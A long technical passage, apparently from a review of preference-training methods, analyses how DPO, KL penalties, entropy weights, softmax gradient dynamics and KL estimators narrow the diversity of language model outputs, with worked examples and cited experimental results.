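g_w · g_l > ‖g_w‖²

that is, when lowering the rejected answer hurts the preferred one more than the direct push helps it. Razin and colleagues' similarity score has the same structure, a product of the two answers minus a square of the preferred one.

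To see where probability goes, Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 responses. They trained on five correct and five incorrect responses but left out the model's most likely response, which was not among the preferred ones. The correct responses gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended. The most likely response also gained probability, although no training pair contained it. This is a small example of squeezing, based on one question and one small model.

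Jian and colleagues also claim that the preferred answer's probability always changes at least as favourably as the rejected one's. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. In the example with three words, the preferred answer "No" falls by 17 percentage points while the rejected answer "Never" falls by only 7, because "No" started with a much higher probability. As a remedy, they propose combining supervised fine-tuning and DPO in one procedure, with an added term that pushes up the preferred answer's probability.

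*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compares several remedies on Pythia-410M, a small open model, using preference data from Anthropic. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the model before preference training.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extra supervised data, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
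| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Under standard DPO, the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35, and that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. If these figures are totals for whole responses, the preferred responses became about 150,000 times less likely. Small changes per token compound, so in a 100-token response this corresponds to a drop of only about 11% in the typical token's probability.

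Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which adds data to the supervised stage before DPO, didn't help the preferred responses here. DPO-Shift, which weakens the push on rejected responses on a fixed schedule, helped little. IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO, which trains toward fixed values of the implied reward, did much better. Both targets are finite, which suggests that much of the damage in this setting comes from DPO increasing the margin without limit when labels are unanimous. A smaller margin is not sufficient, though, since the method with extra supervised data reached nearly the same margin as IPO and still lost 12.20 on the preferred responses.

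Gate-DPO, the method that Mouiche and Bahi propose, weakens the push on a rejected answer once that answer has become unlikely. It computes the typical probability s of the answer's tokens and multiplies the rejected answer's term in the margin by

1 / (1 + exp(−50(s − 0.10)))

The factor is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.02 at s = 0.02. The gate therefore leaves the push on common rejected answers almost unchanged and nearly removes the push on rare ones, which causes the worst squeezing. The researchers also tested the gate on Qwen-0.5B, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, with a second dataset, and report that it consistently reduced squeezing.

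With unlimited data, DPO reaches the usual target because its loss treats the two answers symmetrically. The gate breaks that symmetry, so the formula for the target no longer describes the result of training, though a gated model may keep more of its probability on good answers. The experiments track the probabilities of particular texts and don't count how many different answers users would see, so they don't show how much variety the gate preserves.

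Squeezing also occurs in methods that don't learn from fixed pairs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization, which also lowers the probability of low-scoring samples. The paper derives a score for each token that can identify harmful updates before training applies them.

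## Changing the penalty: forward KL, other divergences and a separate entropy weight

If a small β makes the usual target too narrow, developers could reverse the direction of the KL divergence, replace it with another measure of distance, or weight its entropy term separately. Reversing or replacing the divergence changes how fast probability leaves the worse answers, but equally good answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. A separate entropy weight also changes those relative probabilities.

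### Where "mode-seeking" comes from

Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering, and many researchers conclude that a forward KL penalty would preserve variety. These descriptions come from problems where a simple distribution is used to approximate a complicated one. Suppose a single Gaussian (a bell curve) has to approximate a distribution with two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian with the smallest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the original, so it covers both peaks, but its own peak is at 0, where the original density is only about 2% of its maximum. The Gaussian with the smallest reverse KL covers only one of the peaks, and its reverse KL is about log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

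Reverse KL doesn't always pick one peak, even in this example. With the peaks at −2 and 2, a wide Gaussian over both has a reverse KL of only about 0.23, so it fits better than a Gaussian over just one. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, show a fit of this kind and treat it as a fault, because a language model that behaved this way would generate text from the low-probability region between the peaks. They had to reduce the weight on entropy to 0.6 before the Gaussian covered only one peak.

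GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a distribution whose probabilities could all change independently, and minimizing either divergence recovered every peak. A language model is closer to this case than to a single Gaussian because it can also represent many peaks. The textbook intuition is therefore little help in predicting which penalty gives a more varied target, and we have to derive the target for each penalty.

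### The target under a forward KL penalty

The forward penalty is β · KL(π_ref‖π). Let Λ be the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y) − Λ = 0

and therefore

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

GX-Chen and colleagues derive this target and show that exactly one Λ works for each β, provided the reference model can produce an output with the highest reward. Λ must be above the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative or infinite. As Λ rises from the highest reward, the sum of the probabilities falls from infinity toward zero, so it equals 1 exactly once. Λ has no general formula, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error.

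For the five answers A to E at β = 0.1, Λ is about 1.007. The table compares the two targets.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Reverse, β = 0.1 | Forward, β = 0.1 | Reverse, β = 0.02 | Forward, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.010 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.012 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.186 | 0.073 | 0.0001 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.337 | 0.094 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
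| E | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.458 | 0.725 | 0.987 | 0.943 |
| Average reward | | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Effective number of answers | | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.07 | 1.3 |

With the forward penalty, the probabilities of the worst answers fall roughly in proportion to β as it shrinks, instead of exponentially in 1/β as with the reverse penalty, so A still has 1% at β = 0.02. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favor of the better one at β = 0.001 are about 200 to 1 under the forward penalty and more than 10⁴³ to 1 under the reverse one. Both targets still put all their probability on E as β approaches 0. E reaches 99% at β ≈ 0.019 with the reverse penalty and at β ≈ 0.0035 with the forward one.

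At β = 0.1, however, the forward target puts 72% on the best answer, E, compared with 46% for the reverse target. It also has a slightly lower average reward and fewer effective answers. It keeps some probability on the poor answers A and B, and gives less than the reverse target does to C and D, which are nearly as good as E.

The forward and reverse penalties aren't equally strong at the same β, and no single conversion factor makes them equivalent. A reverse penalty with β ≈ 0.11 matches the forward target's average reward but gives 3.3 effective answers, compared with the forward target's 2.6. Matching E's share of 72% requires a reverse penalty with β ≈ 0.053.

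Dymetman showed that the usual target has the smallest reverse KL of any distribution with the same average reward. If the reference model gives every output the same probability, the distribution with the smallest reverse KL also has the highest entropy. In that case, no other penalty can give a more varied target with the same average reward, so the narrowing can't be blamed on reverse KL.

### Outputs the reference model never produces

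The forward penalty has another weakness. It averages over the reference model's outputs, so an output that the reference model never produces adds nothing to the penalty, however likely the policy makes it. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the forward target can put probability on such outputs if their rewards are higher than those of any output the reference model can produce.

Suppose a sixth answer, F, has a reward of 1.2 and a reference probability of zero. At β = 0.1, the forward target gives F 82%, while the reverse target gives it zero. Real language models give every string some probability, but the result barely changes if that probability is tiny. If F's reference probability is 10⁻³⁰, the forward target still gives it 82%, and the reverse target gives it less than 10⁻²⁷.

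F could be an excellent answer that the reference model misses, or it could be gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores highly, like the string that Ziegler and colleagues' classifier rated as positive. The reverse KL penalty is better suited to keeping a policy away from such gibberish.

### Other divergences

Forward and reverse KL belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each one is the average, over the reference model's outputs, of f(π/π_ref), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL. The same derivation as before leads to

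π(y) = π_ref(y) · g((r(y) − λ)/β)

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula holds as long as the penalty doesn't push any probability to exactly zero.

The multiplier λ has to be inside g. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) first gives a version that leaves λ out and divides by a constant Z instead. That works for reverse KL because g is an exponential, which turns subtraction into division. For forward KL, it would make the probabilities proportional to π_ref/r, so the worst of the five answers would get 68% and the best less than 2%. The paper goes on to use the correct version, so the slip doesn't affect its method.

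Changing to another f-divergence doesn't remove the reference model's bias, as Xiao and colleagues claim and the correct formula confirms. Two answers with equal rewards get the same value of g, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. If people are evenly split between coffee and tea and the reference model gives coffee 90%, every f-divergence penalty leaves it at 90%.

When rewards differ, the size of the bias can depend on whether the penalty is forward or reverse KL. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee, but the reference model gives it only 1%. At β = 1, coffee gets 2.3% under reverse KL and 5.1% under forward KL. Forward KL can also give positive probability to an answer that has zero reference probability, as F shows.

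Other members of the family behave differently at the same β. For the five answers at β = 0.1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives E about 92% of the probability. The chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², gives E only 16% but reduces A's probability to zero. The results differ partly because the penalties differ in strength. For small departures from the reference model, the Jensen–Shannon penalty in Wang and colleagues' definition is half as strong as either KL penalty, and the chi-squared penalty is twice as strong.

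### What f-DPO found in 2023

Wang and colleagues used the general formula to extend direct preference optimization (DPO). Their method, f-DPO, replaces each log-ratio in the loss with the derivative of f evaluated at π/π_ref. The unknown constant cancels, as it does in ordinary DPO.

Pythia-2.8B, an open model, was trained on a dialogue preference dataset from Anthropic, and 25 responses were sampled for each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap in wording, so a lower value means more variety. The α-divergences lie between reverse KL (α = 0) and forward KL (α = 1).

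| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Forward KL gave the most varied responses and reverse KL the least, which Wang and colleagues attributed to reverse KL's mode-seeking property. The order was the same in an experiment with film reviews. But forward KL also lowered accuracy by 13 points. If accuracy means how often the model ranks the preferred response in a pair above the other, guessing would score 50%, so the model trained with forward KL had learned little about people's preferences. A model that has learned little will also stay about as varied as the reference model.

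The table has only one result for each divergence. A larger β with reverse KL might have produced the same variety with the same loss of accuracy. To show that the divergence itself matters, Wang and colleagues would have needed to vary β as well and compare the variety of models at equal accuracy.

When they subtracted a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, training became unstable, because these penalties vary over a much wider range than the reverse KL penalty. Adding the penalty as a separate loss worked better.

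### A separate weight for entropy

The ordinary penalty gives its entropy bonus and its bonus for likely text the same weight, β. Let the weight on entropy be γ instead:

J(π) = E[r(y)] + γ · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y)]

Setting the derivative to zero, with λ as the multiplier again, gives

r(y) − γ log π(y) − γ + β log π_ref(y) − λ = 0

and so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/γ) · exp(r(y)/γ)

When γ = β, this is the usual target. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* derives the formula for a method called Soft Preference Learning. Several lines of one proof have the wrong sign on the reference term, but the result is correct. GX-Chen and colleagues reach the same target by adding an entropy bonus to the ordinary penalty, so γ equals β plus the weight of the bonus.

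The new target is the usual one raised to the power β/γ and rescaled to sum to 1. This is equivalent to sampling whole outputs at a temperature of γ/β, which the paper calls a global temperature. Unlike a change of divergence, it alters the odds between equally good answers. In the prime-number example, 13 is 60 times as likely as 19 under the reference model. This ratio falls to √60 ≈ 7.7 with γ = 2β and rises to 167 with γ = 0.8β.

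The entropy weight γ cannot change which of two outputs is more likely, because raising probabilities to a positive power preserves their order. β alone determines when a rarer, better answer becomes more likely than a more common one. Developers can therefore set the order with β, then use γ to adjust how steeply the probabilities fall.

This separation helps when preferences are divided. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee, with γ = 1 and β = 0.1. The trained model gives coffee 70% if the reference model is evenly split, 65% if the reference model gives it 10%, and 74% if the reference model gives it 90%. With the ordinary penalty at β = 1, coffee gets 21% if the reference model gives it 10% and 95% if the reference model gives it 90%.

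A separate entropy weight, γ, also helps when raters prefer familiar wording. Their bias raises the weight on the bonus for likely text from β to β + α, so the exponent on the reference model becomes (β + α)/γ. Setting γ = β + α returns the exponent to 1, but true quality then has less influence because it is divided by β + α instead of β.

### Why a high global temperature should produce nonsense

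Unlike a token-level temperature, a global temperature adjusts the probability of each choice based on how many continuations it leaves open. Suppose a story has two equally likely openings, one with a single continuation and the other with 100 equally likely continuations. A token-level temperature of 2 leaves the openings at 50% each, while a global temperature of 2 raises the second opening to 91%.

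Most possible continuations are nonsense. Suppose each token in a 20-token string has a reference probability of one in a million, so the whole string has probability 10⁻¹²⁰. A global temperature of 11 turns this into a weight of about 10⁻¹¹. If most of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible strings are like this, their combined weight is about 10⁸³, far more than that of all sensible replies unless the rewards differ enormously.

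Yet *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* tested global temperatures up to 11 and reports that the trained models never wrote mostly nonsense, so they must have been far from the exact target. The likely reason is the loss, a version of DPO with γ on the policy's log-odds and β on the reference model's. It compares only responses in the dataset, which are readable, so training evens out the probabilities of readable texts without rewarding unreadable ones.

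### Experiments that raise the entropy weight

In its first set of experiments, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct on dialogue preferences with β = 0.1. It sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than ordinary DPO with a higher token temperature in all nine pairings. It also beat DPO combined with other common sampling methods in six of the nine.

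The second set tested whether variety helps a model solve mathematics problems when it can try many times. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. On hard school-level problems with 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised token temperature. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84 attempts.

Hard problems benefit because a small gain in the success rate per attempt adds up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 72%. Doubling that rate to 2% raises the chance to 92%. If an easy problem's success rate falls from 50% to 40%, at least one success in 128 attempts remains almost certain. Variety can therefore lower the average success rate of single attempts and still increase the number of problems solved.

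The third set measured calibration on two multiple-choice tests, meaning how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Ordinary DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. Raising the global temperature corrected this, and raising it further made the model better calibrated than the original, with about the same accuracy.

### Experiments that lower it

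Omura and colleagues use the same loss, which they call H-DPO, but mostly recommend the opposite setting, with γ slightly below β. They reason that people often sample from trained models at a temperature below 1, so it makes sense to train for a sharper distribution directly. They trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and averaged the results over three runs.

| γ/β | School mathematics | Programming | Multiple choice | Following instructions | Entropy |
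|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

Scores rose on every test at 0.95 and 0.9, and entropy fell, as the formula predicts. The gains are small. The 2.4-point gain in mathematics is about as large as the variation between runs, although the programming gain at 0.95 is well above it.

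Omura and colleagues nevertheless say that H-DPO gives more diverse outputs, meaning that the sharper models still perform well at a higher sampling temperature. On the multiple-choice test, a model trained with a smaller γ had more entropy than one trained with ordinary DPO when their temperatures were set to give the same score. At a temperature of 1, the model with the smaller γ gives less varied outputs.

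The two papers' results conflict less than their recommendations do. When Omura and colleagues gave their models more than 100 attempts at each programming problem, γ = 1.1β did better than ordinary DPO. They suggest that programming benefits from variety because a problem usually has many valid solutions, while mathematics benefits from precision. The gains in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also came from many attempts at hard problems. The best entropy weight therefore depends on the task and on how many outputs someone draws.

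### Is reverse KL to blame?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) collapses because it minimizes reverse KL, which makes the policy concentrate on the first good solution it finds. But their derivation supports the conclusion that the collapse comes from the target, not the direction of the divergence. They start from reward maximization with an entropy bonus, whose target is proportional to exp(r/α), where α is now the weight of the bonus. Since GRPO has no such bonus, they let α go to zero, and the target shrinks to the single best output. A policy that minimized forward KL to this target would also produce only that output.

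GX-Chen and colleagues say that variety depends mainly on the target, and that β, the rewards and the reference model matter more than the type of KL. They also show that using a forward KL penalty doesn't turn training into forward KL minimization. The average reward still depends on the policy's own samples, and the gradient of the whole objective doesn't match that of a forward KL to any fixed target. Minimizing forward KL to the usual target would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from that target. Some methods approximate this by generating many answers and training on the best ones.

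GX-Chen and colleagues cite work by Tang and Munos suggesting that some implementations, including GRPO, may have estimated the forward KL by accident. This possibility is another reason GRPO is an awkward example of the harm done by reverse KL.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, it gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(r/α), this time with a positive α, and penalizes the squared differences between these targets and the policy's shares of the same group. Li and colleagues chose squared error because the gradient of the forward KL can become extremely large when the policy gives an answer very little probability. Within a group, squared error, forward KL and reverse KL all reach their minimum when the two sets of shares agree.

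To avoid favouring short answers, DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token. A perfect match to the target then makes two equally good answers of the same length equally likely, which breaks the ratio rule much as Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation does. But if two 100-token answers have rewards of 1 and 0 and α = 1, a perfect match requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 1, which makes the better answer e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Li and colleagues' statement that the policy would sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α) is therefore wrong for answers of more than one token.

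On text problems such as route planning, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best, DMPO raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. On versions with images, it raised the measure from 38.4% to 43.1%. These results suggest that DMPO explores better, but they don't show that reverse KL causes GRPO's collapse, because DMPO changes both the target and the loss.

Kruszewski and colleagues make a narrower case against reverse KL, about how a policy approaches its target rather than which target the penalty defines. That could matter when a model cannot represent the target or training stops early. But switching to a forward KL penalty does not reliably keep probability from concentrating. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to answer 1 or 2 at random, ordinary training with either forward or reverse KL failed to keep both answers.

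## When training narrows a model further than its target

A penalized training run is not guaranteed to reach its target. When two answers have equal reward, the target gives them the same relative odds as the reference model. But in the 1-or-2 experiment, nearly every run lost one of two equally rewarded answers. Gradient steps on sampled text can cause this even when the rewards are equal, because they strengthen an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it.

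### Common answers grow faster

Suppose a model chooses among a few whole outcomes. Each has a score z_i and a softmax probability p_i = exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_k). Raising z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. The average reward r̄ = Σ p_k r_k therefore changes at the rate

∂r̄/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − r̄)

Gradient ascent moves each score at this rate. Researchers call r_i − r̄ the advantage of outcome i. The rate includes the factor p_i because training reinforces an outcome only when the model samples it.

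Suppose one correct answer has probability 0.3, another correct answer has 0.1, and the wrong answers, treated as a single outcome, have 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. Their scores rise at rates of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The more likely answer's score therefore rises faster, even though the checker gives both answers the same reward.

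The sum of the three scores stays constant along this path, and so does the difference between exp(−z) for the rarer answer and exp(−z) for the more common one. Together, these two quantities determine the odds at every level of accuracy.

| Accuracy | Odds, commoner to rarer | Rarer answer's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 90% | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 99% | 24 to 1 | 4% |
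| 99.9% | 74 to 1 | 1.3% |

In the target, the odds would be 3 to 1 in every row. The drift slows as accuracy rises, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero. Late in training, each tenfold cut in the error rate takes about ten times as long as the previous one and roughly triples the odds.

A common answer can even gain probability faster than a better one for a while. If the checker scores the more common answer 0.9 and the rarer one 1.0, the rates are 0.159 for the common answer and 0.063 for the rarer one.

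The effect depends on how the algorithm uses rewards to change scores. *Natural* policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the shape of the softmax, moves each score by the advantage, without the factor p_i, so the odds between equally rewarded answers stay the same. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, analyses an idealized update of this kind and finds that it reweights the starting policy exponentially, as the target formula does.

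### The pull of the KL term

With the penalty, each score moves at the rate

p_i · [(r_i − r̄) − β (log(p_i/π_ref,i) − KL)]

where KL is the current divergence from the reference model. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the penalty exerts no pull at all. It responds only once the probabilities have moved.

In the 90% row of the table, the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The reward still widens the log-odds between the correct answers at a rate of 0.07, while the penalty narrows them at a rate of 0.36β. With β = 0.1, the penalty's rate is 0.036, about half of what is needed to stop the widening. With β = 0.001, it is 0.0004.

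The penalty should still bring the model to the target eventually. If every outcome has positive probability, the scores stop changing only when all the brackets are zero, which happens only at the target. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found the same in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. In their toy problem with 100 actions, two separate regions earned equal rewards, and GRPO covered both at every positive β they tried.

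The factor p_i also multiplies the penalty's effect on an answer's score, so an answer that has become rare recovers very slowly. Suppose an answer with a reference probability of 0.1 has fallen to one in a million, and β = 0.001. The penalty then raises its score at a rate of about 10⁻⁸, while the leading answer's score started to climb at a rate of 0.18.

### Chance decides between equals

This assumes exact gradients. Real training estimates them from a few samples, so two answers that start out equally likely can end up with different probabilities by chance.

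Suppose two correct answers each have probability 0.2, and we draw a group of eight samples. In 78% of such groups, one of the two answers appears more often than the other, and GRPO raises its score more. The next group comes from the updated policy, so that answer is now slightly more likely to appear. The reward does not restore the balance. A run can therefore settle on either answer, even one that was initially less common.

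Rare answers are also often missing from the sampled data. An answer with probability 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 samples, and one with probability 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) prove that the expected size of the update to an answer's score shrinks in proportion to the answer's probability.

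### Is expected reward itself to blame?

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu derive the softmax gradient above and draw the much stronger conclusion that maximizing average reward makes collapse inevitable with any optimization algorithm.

This claim is too strong. Once a policy is always correct, every mixture of correct answers has the same average reward, so the objective does not favor collapse. d'Aliberti and colleagues point this out and attribute the concentration to the training dynamics. Natural gradient, applied to the same objective, does not change the relative odds of correct answers. Sinha and colleagues also describe the dominant answer's odds as growing exponentially, but with equal rewards the growth slows as errors disappear. Their derivation does show that ordinary training can concentrate probability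 even without an exploration problem or a flaw in the reward.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the factor p_i, and the scores move at the rate

r_i − p_i Σ r_k

In the example, the rarer correct answer now rises at a rate of 0.8 and the more common one at 0.4. The probabilities stop changing when each outcome's probability equals its share of the total reward, so the two correct answers end at 50% each.

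That target is different, but not always better. Suppose one excellent outcome has reward 1 and 1,000 poor ones each have reward 0.1. If probability is proportional to reward, the poor outcomes together get 99% of it. The method suits checkers that give wrong answers a reward of exactly zero, because those answers then get no probability.

The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency within the group, with a lower limit so that a single rare sample doesn't dominate the update. Sinha and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3 4B, an open-weight model, using puzzles with a known list of valid answers. The table gives the share of valid answers that the trained model produced, averaged over five runs. Both methods used a KL penalty.

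| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions that fit the data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the first depends on the settings. The 43.9% comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and lower limit, and groups of four reached only 17.6%.

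The molecule results warrant more caution. On the standard design task, the number of molecules with a reward above 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371. On the amide-only task, ordinary REINVENT found one molecule above 0.80 and IPS-GRPO found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues got 5,433 from ordinary REINVENT on a similar task with twice as many evaluations, so the one-molecule baseline looks unusually weak.

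Counting repeats works only if outcomes repeat exactly. For images and other continuous outputs, *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides each output's reward by a measure of how densely the group's outputs cluster around it. In a navigation test with four equally good destinations, GRPO sent every run to one destination, while the scaled version sent between 24% and 26% of runs to each. GRPO's average reward was higher (6.96 against 4.59) because it had settled near the top of one reward peak. Its concentration on one destination is a failure only if users also want runs to reach the other three.

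### What a stronger penalty buys

If the KL penalty is too weak to preserve the odds, developers could raise β. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested this with a benchmark whose checker determines whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct samples use different solutions.

The unpenalized runs sharply narrowed the models' outputs. The tests covered three small models on two kinds of task, with 64 fresh responses per prompt, and compared only prompts that had at least two correct responses both before and after training. Diversity fell in all 30 runs, although every correct solution earned the same reward.

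They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. In PantryPlan, the model must produce a set of ingredients that meets nutritional limits, and in MathIR, it must produce the steps that solve an algebra problem. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight samples is correct.

| Task and method | Diversity | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
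| MathIR, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, training with the strong KL penalty kept diversity at about 0.91, the starting model's level, and beat the alternative method on both measures. But on MathIR, the model trained with the same β failed most problems even with eight tries.

The target formula suggests why. At β = 0.3, the odds of a correct answer can rise by a factor of at most e^(1/0.3) ≈ 28. That is enough for a model that already succeeds fairly often, but a model that starts with a success rate of 0.1% reaches only 2.7%, or about a 20% chance of at least one correct answer in eight tries. A strong penalty therefore works where the reference model is already varied and competent, and one β can't suit tasks that differ this much in difficulty.

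The replay method in the table stores one correct example of each solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally, even if the model stops generating some of them. If a prompt has k stored solutions, replay changes the score of each at a rate proportional to 1/k − p, where p is the model's probability of producing that solution. This rate stays positive as p goes to zero.

Averaged over five tasks, replay raised diversity from 0.004 to 0.372 and pass@8 from 0.444 to 0.796. Giving the ordinary method 50% more samples, through either longer training or larger groups, had almost no effect. Storing only one solution per prompt raised diversity to 0.218 and pass@8 to 0.707, so a good part of the benefit comes from keeping successful solutions rather than from balancing them. Replay can't help with solutions that the model never samples.

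### When the penalty is not the intended one

The penalty a run applies depends on both β and how the program estimates the KL divergence from sampled text, so the nominal β may not describe it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators, both computed token by token. K1 is the usual log-ratio, log(π/π_ref). K3 is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), which usually varies less from sample to sample. Both have the right average, but training uses their gradients, which can be wrong.

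A program can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The second method misses the part of the gradient that comes from the policy changing which texts it samples. For K1, the average of the remaining gradient is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. On average, the model then gets no penalty, even with β = 1.

| Estimator and place | Average effect | Training on mathematics |
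|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct reverse KL gradient | Stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | None, only noise | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL on each token | Stable, lower scores |

The last row is the usual choice in GRPO. Averaging its gradient over the policy's samples weights the terms by π_ref instead of π, which turns the penalty into a forward KL at each token. This supports Tang and Munos's suspicion that some implementations had switched divergences by accident.

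For a single choice among outcomes, the forward KL penalty pulls an answer's score back at an average rate of β(π_ref − π), which doesn't vanish when the answer becomes rare. But if the answer's probability has fallen from 0.1 to one in a million, that pull comes from about one sample in a million, weighted by 100,000, and most training runs would end before drawing that sample.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four values of β from 0.05 to 1. At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than using K3 in the loss. The average relative gain for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, and for Llama it was 16% and 4%. The experiments show that a misplaced estimator can remove or distort the protection that β is supposed to give, but they don't show how much narrowing this causes in practice because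 they didn't measure variety.

### Does training lose answers the base model could find?

The sharpest dispute about narrowing concerns pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries. If a model is right with probability p on each try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the exact target raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1/β on every prompt, so it never lowers the chance of getting at least one correct answer in a given number of tries. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92.4% chance of succeeding within 256 tries. Even the mild target at β = 1 raises this chance to 99.9%.

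In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained on verifiable rewards, and ran similar tests on programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

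Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. However, they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens. These settings make a narrow distribution even narrower, so a correct answer that still has a low probability under the policy may never appear.

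They conclude that the base model's abilities set an upper bound on what this training can achieve. The target formula partly supports this, since reweighting can't give probability to outputs that have zero probability under the base model. But an upper bound doesn't explain why a trained model would lose abilities the base model had, so if the measured losses are real, something in training caused them.

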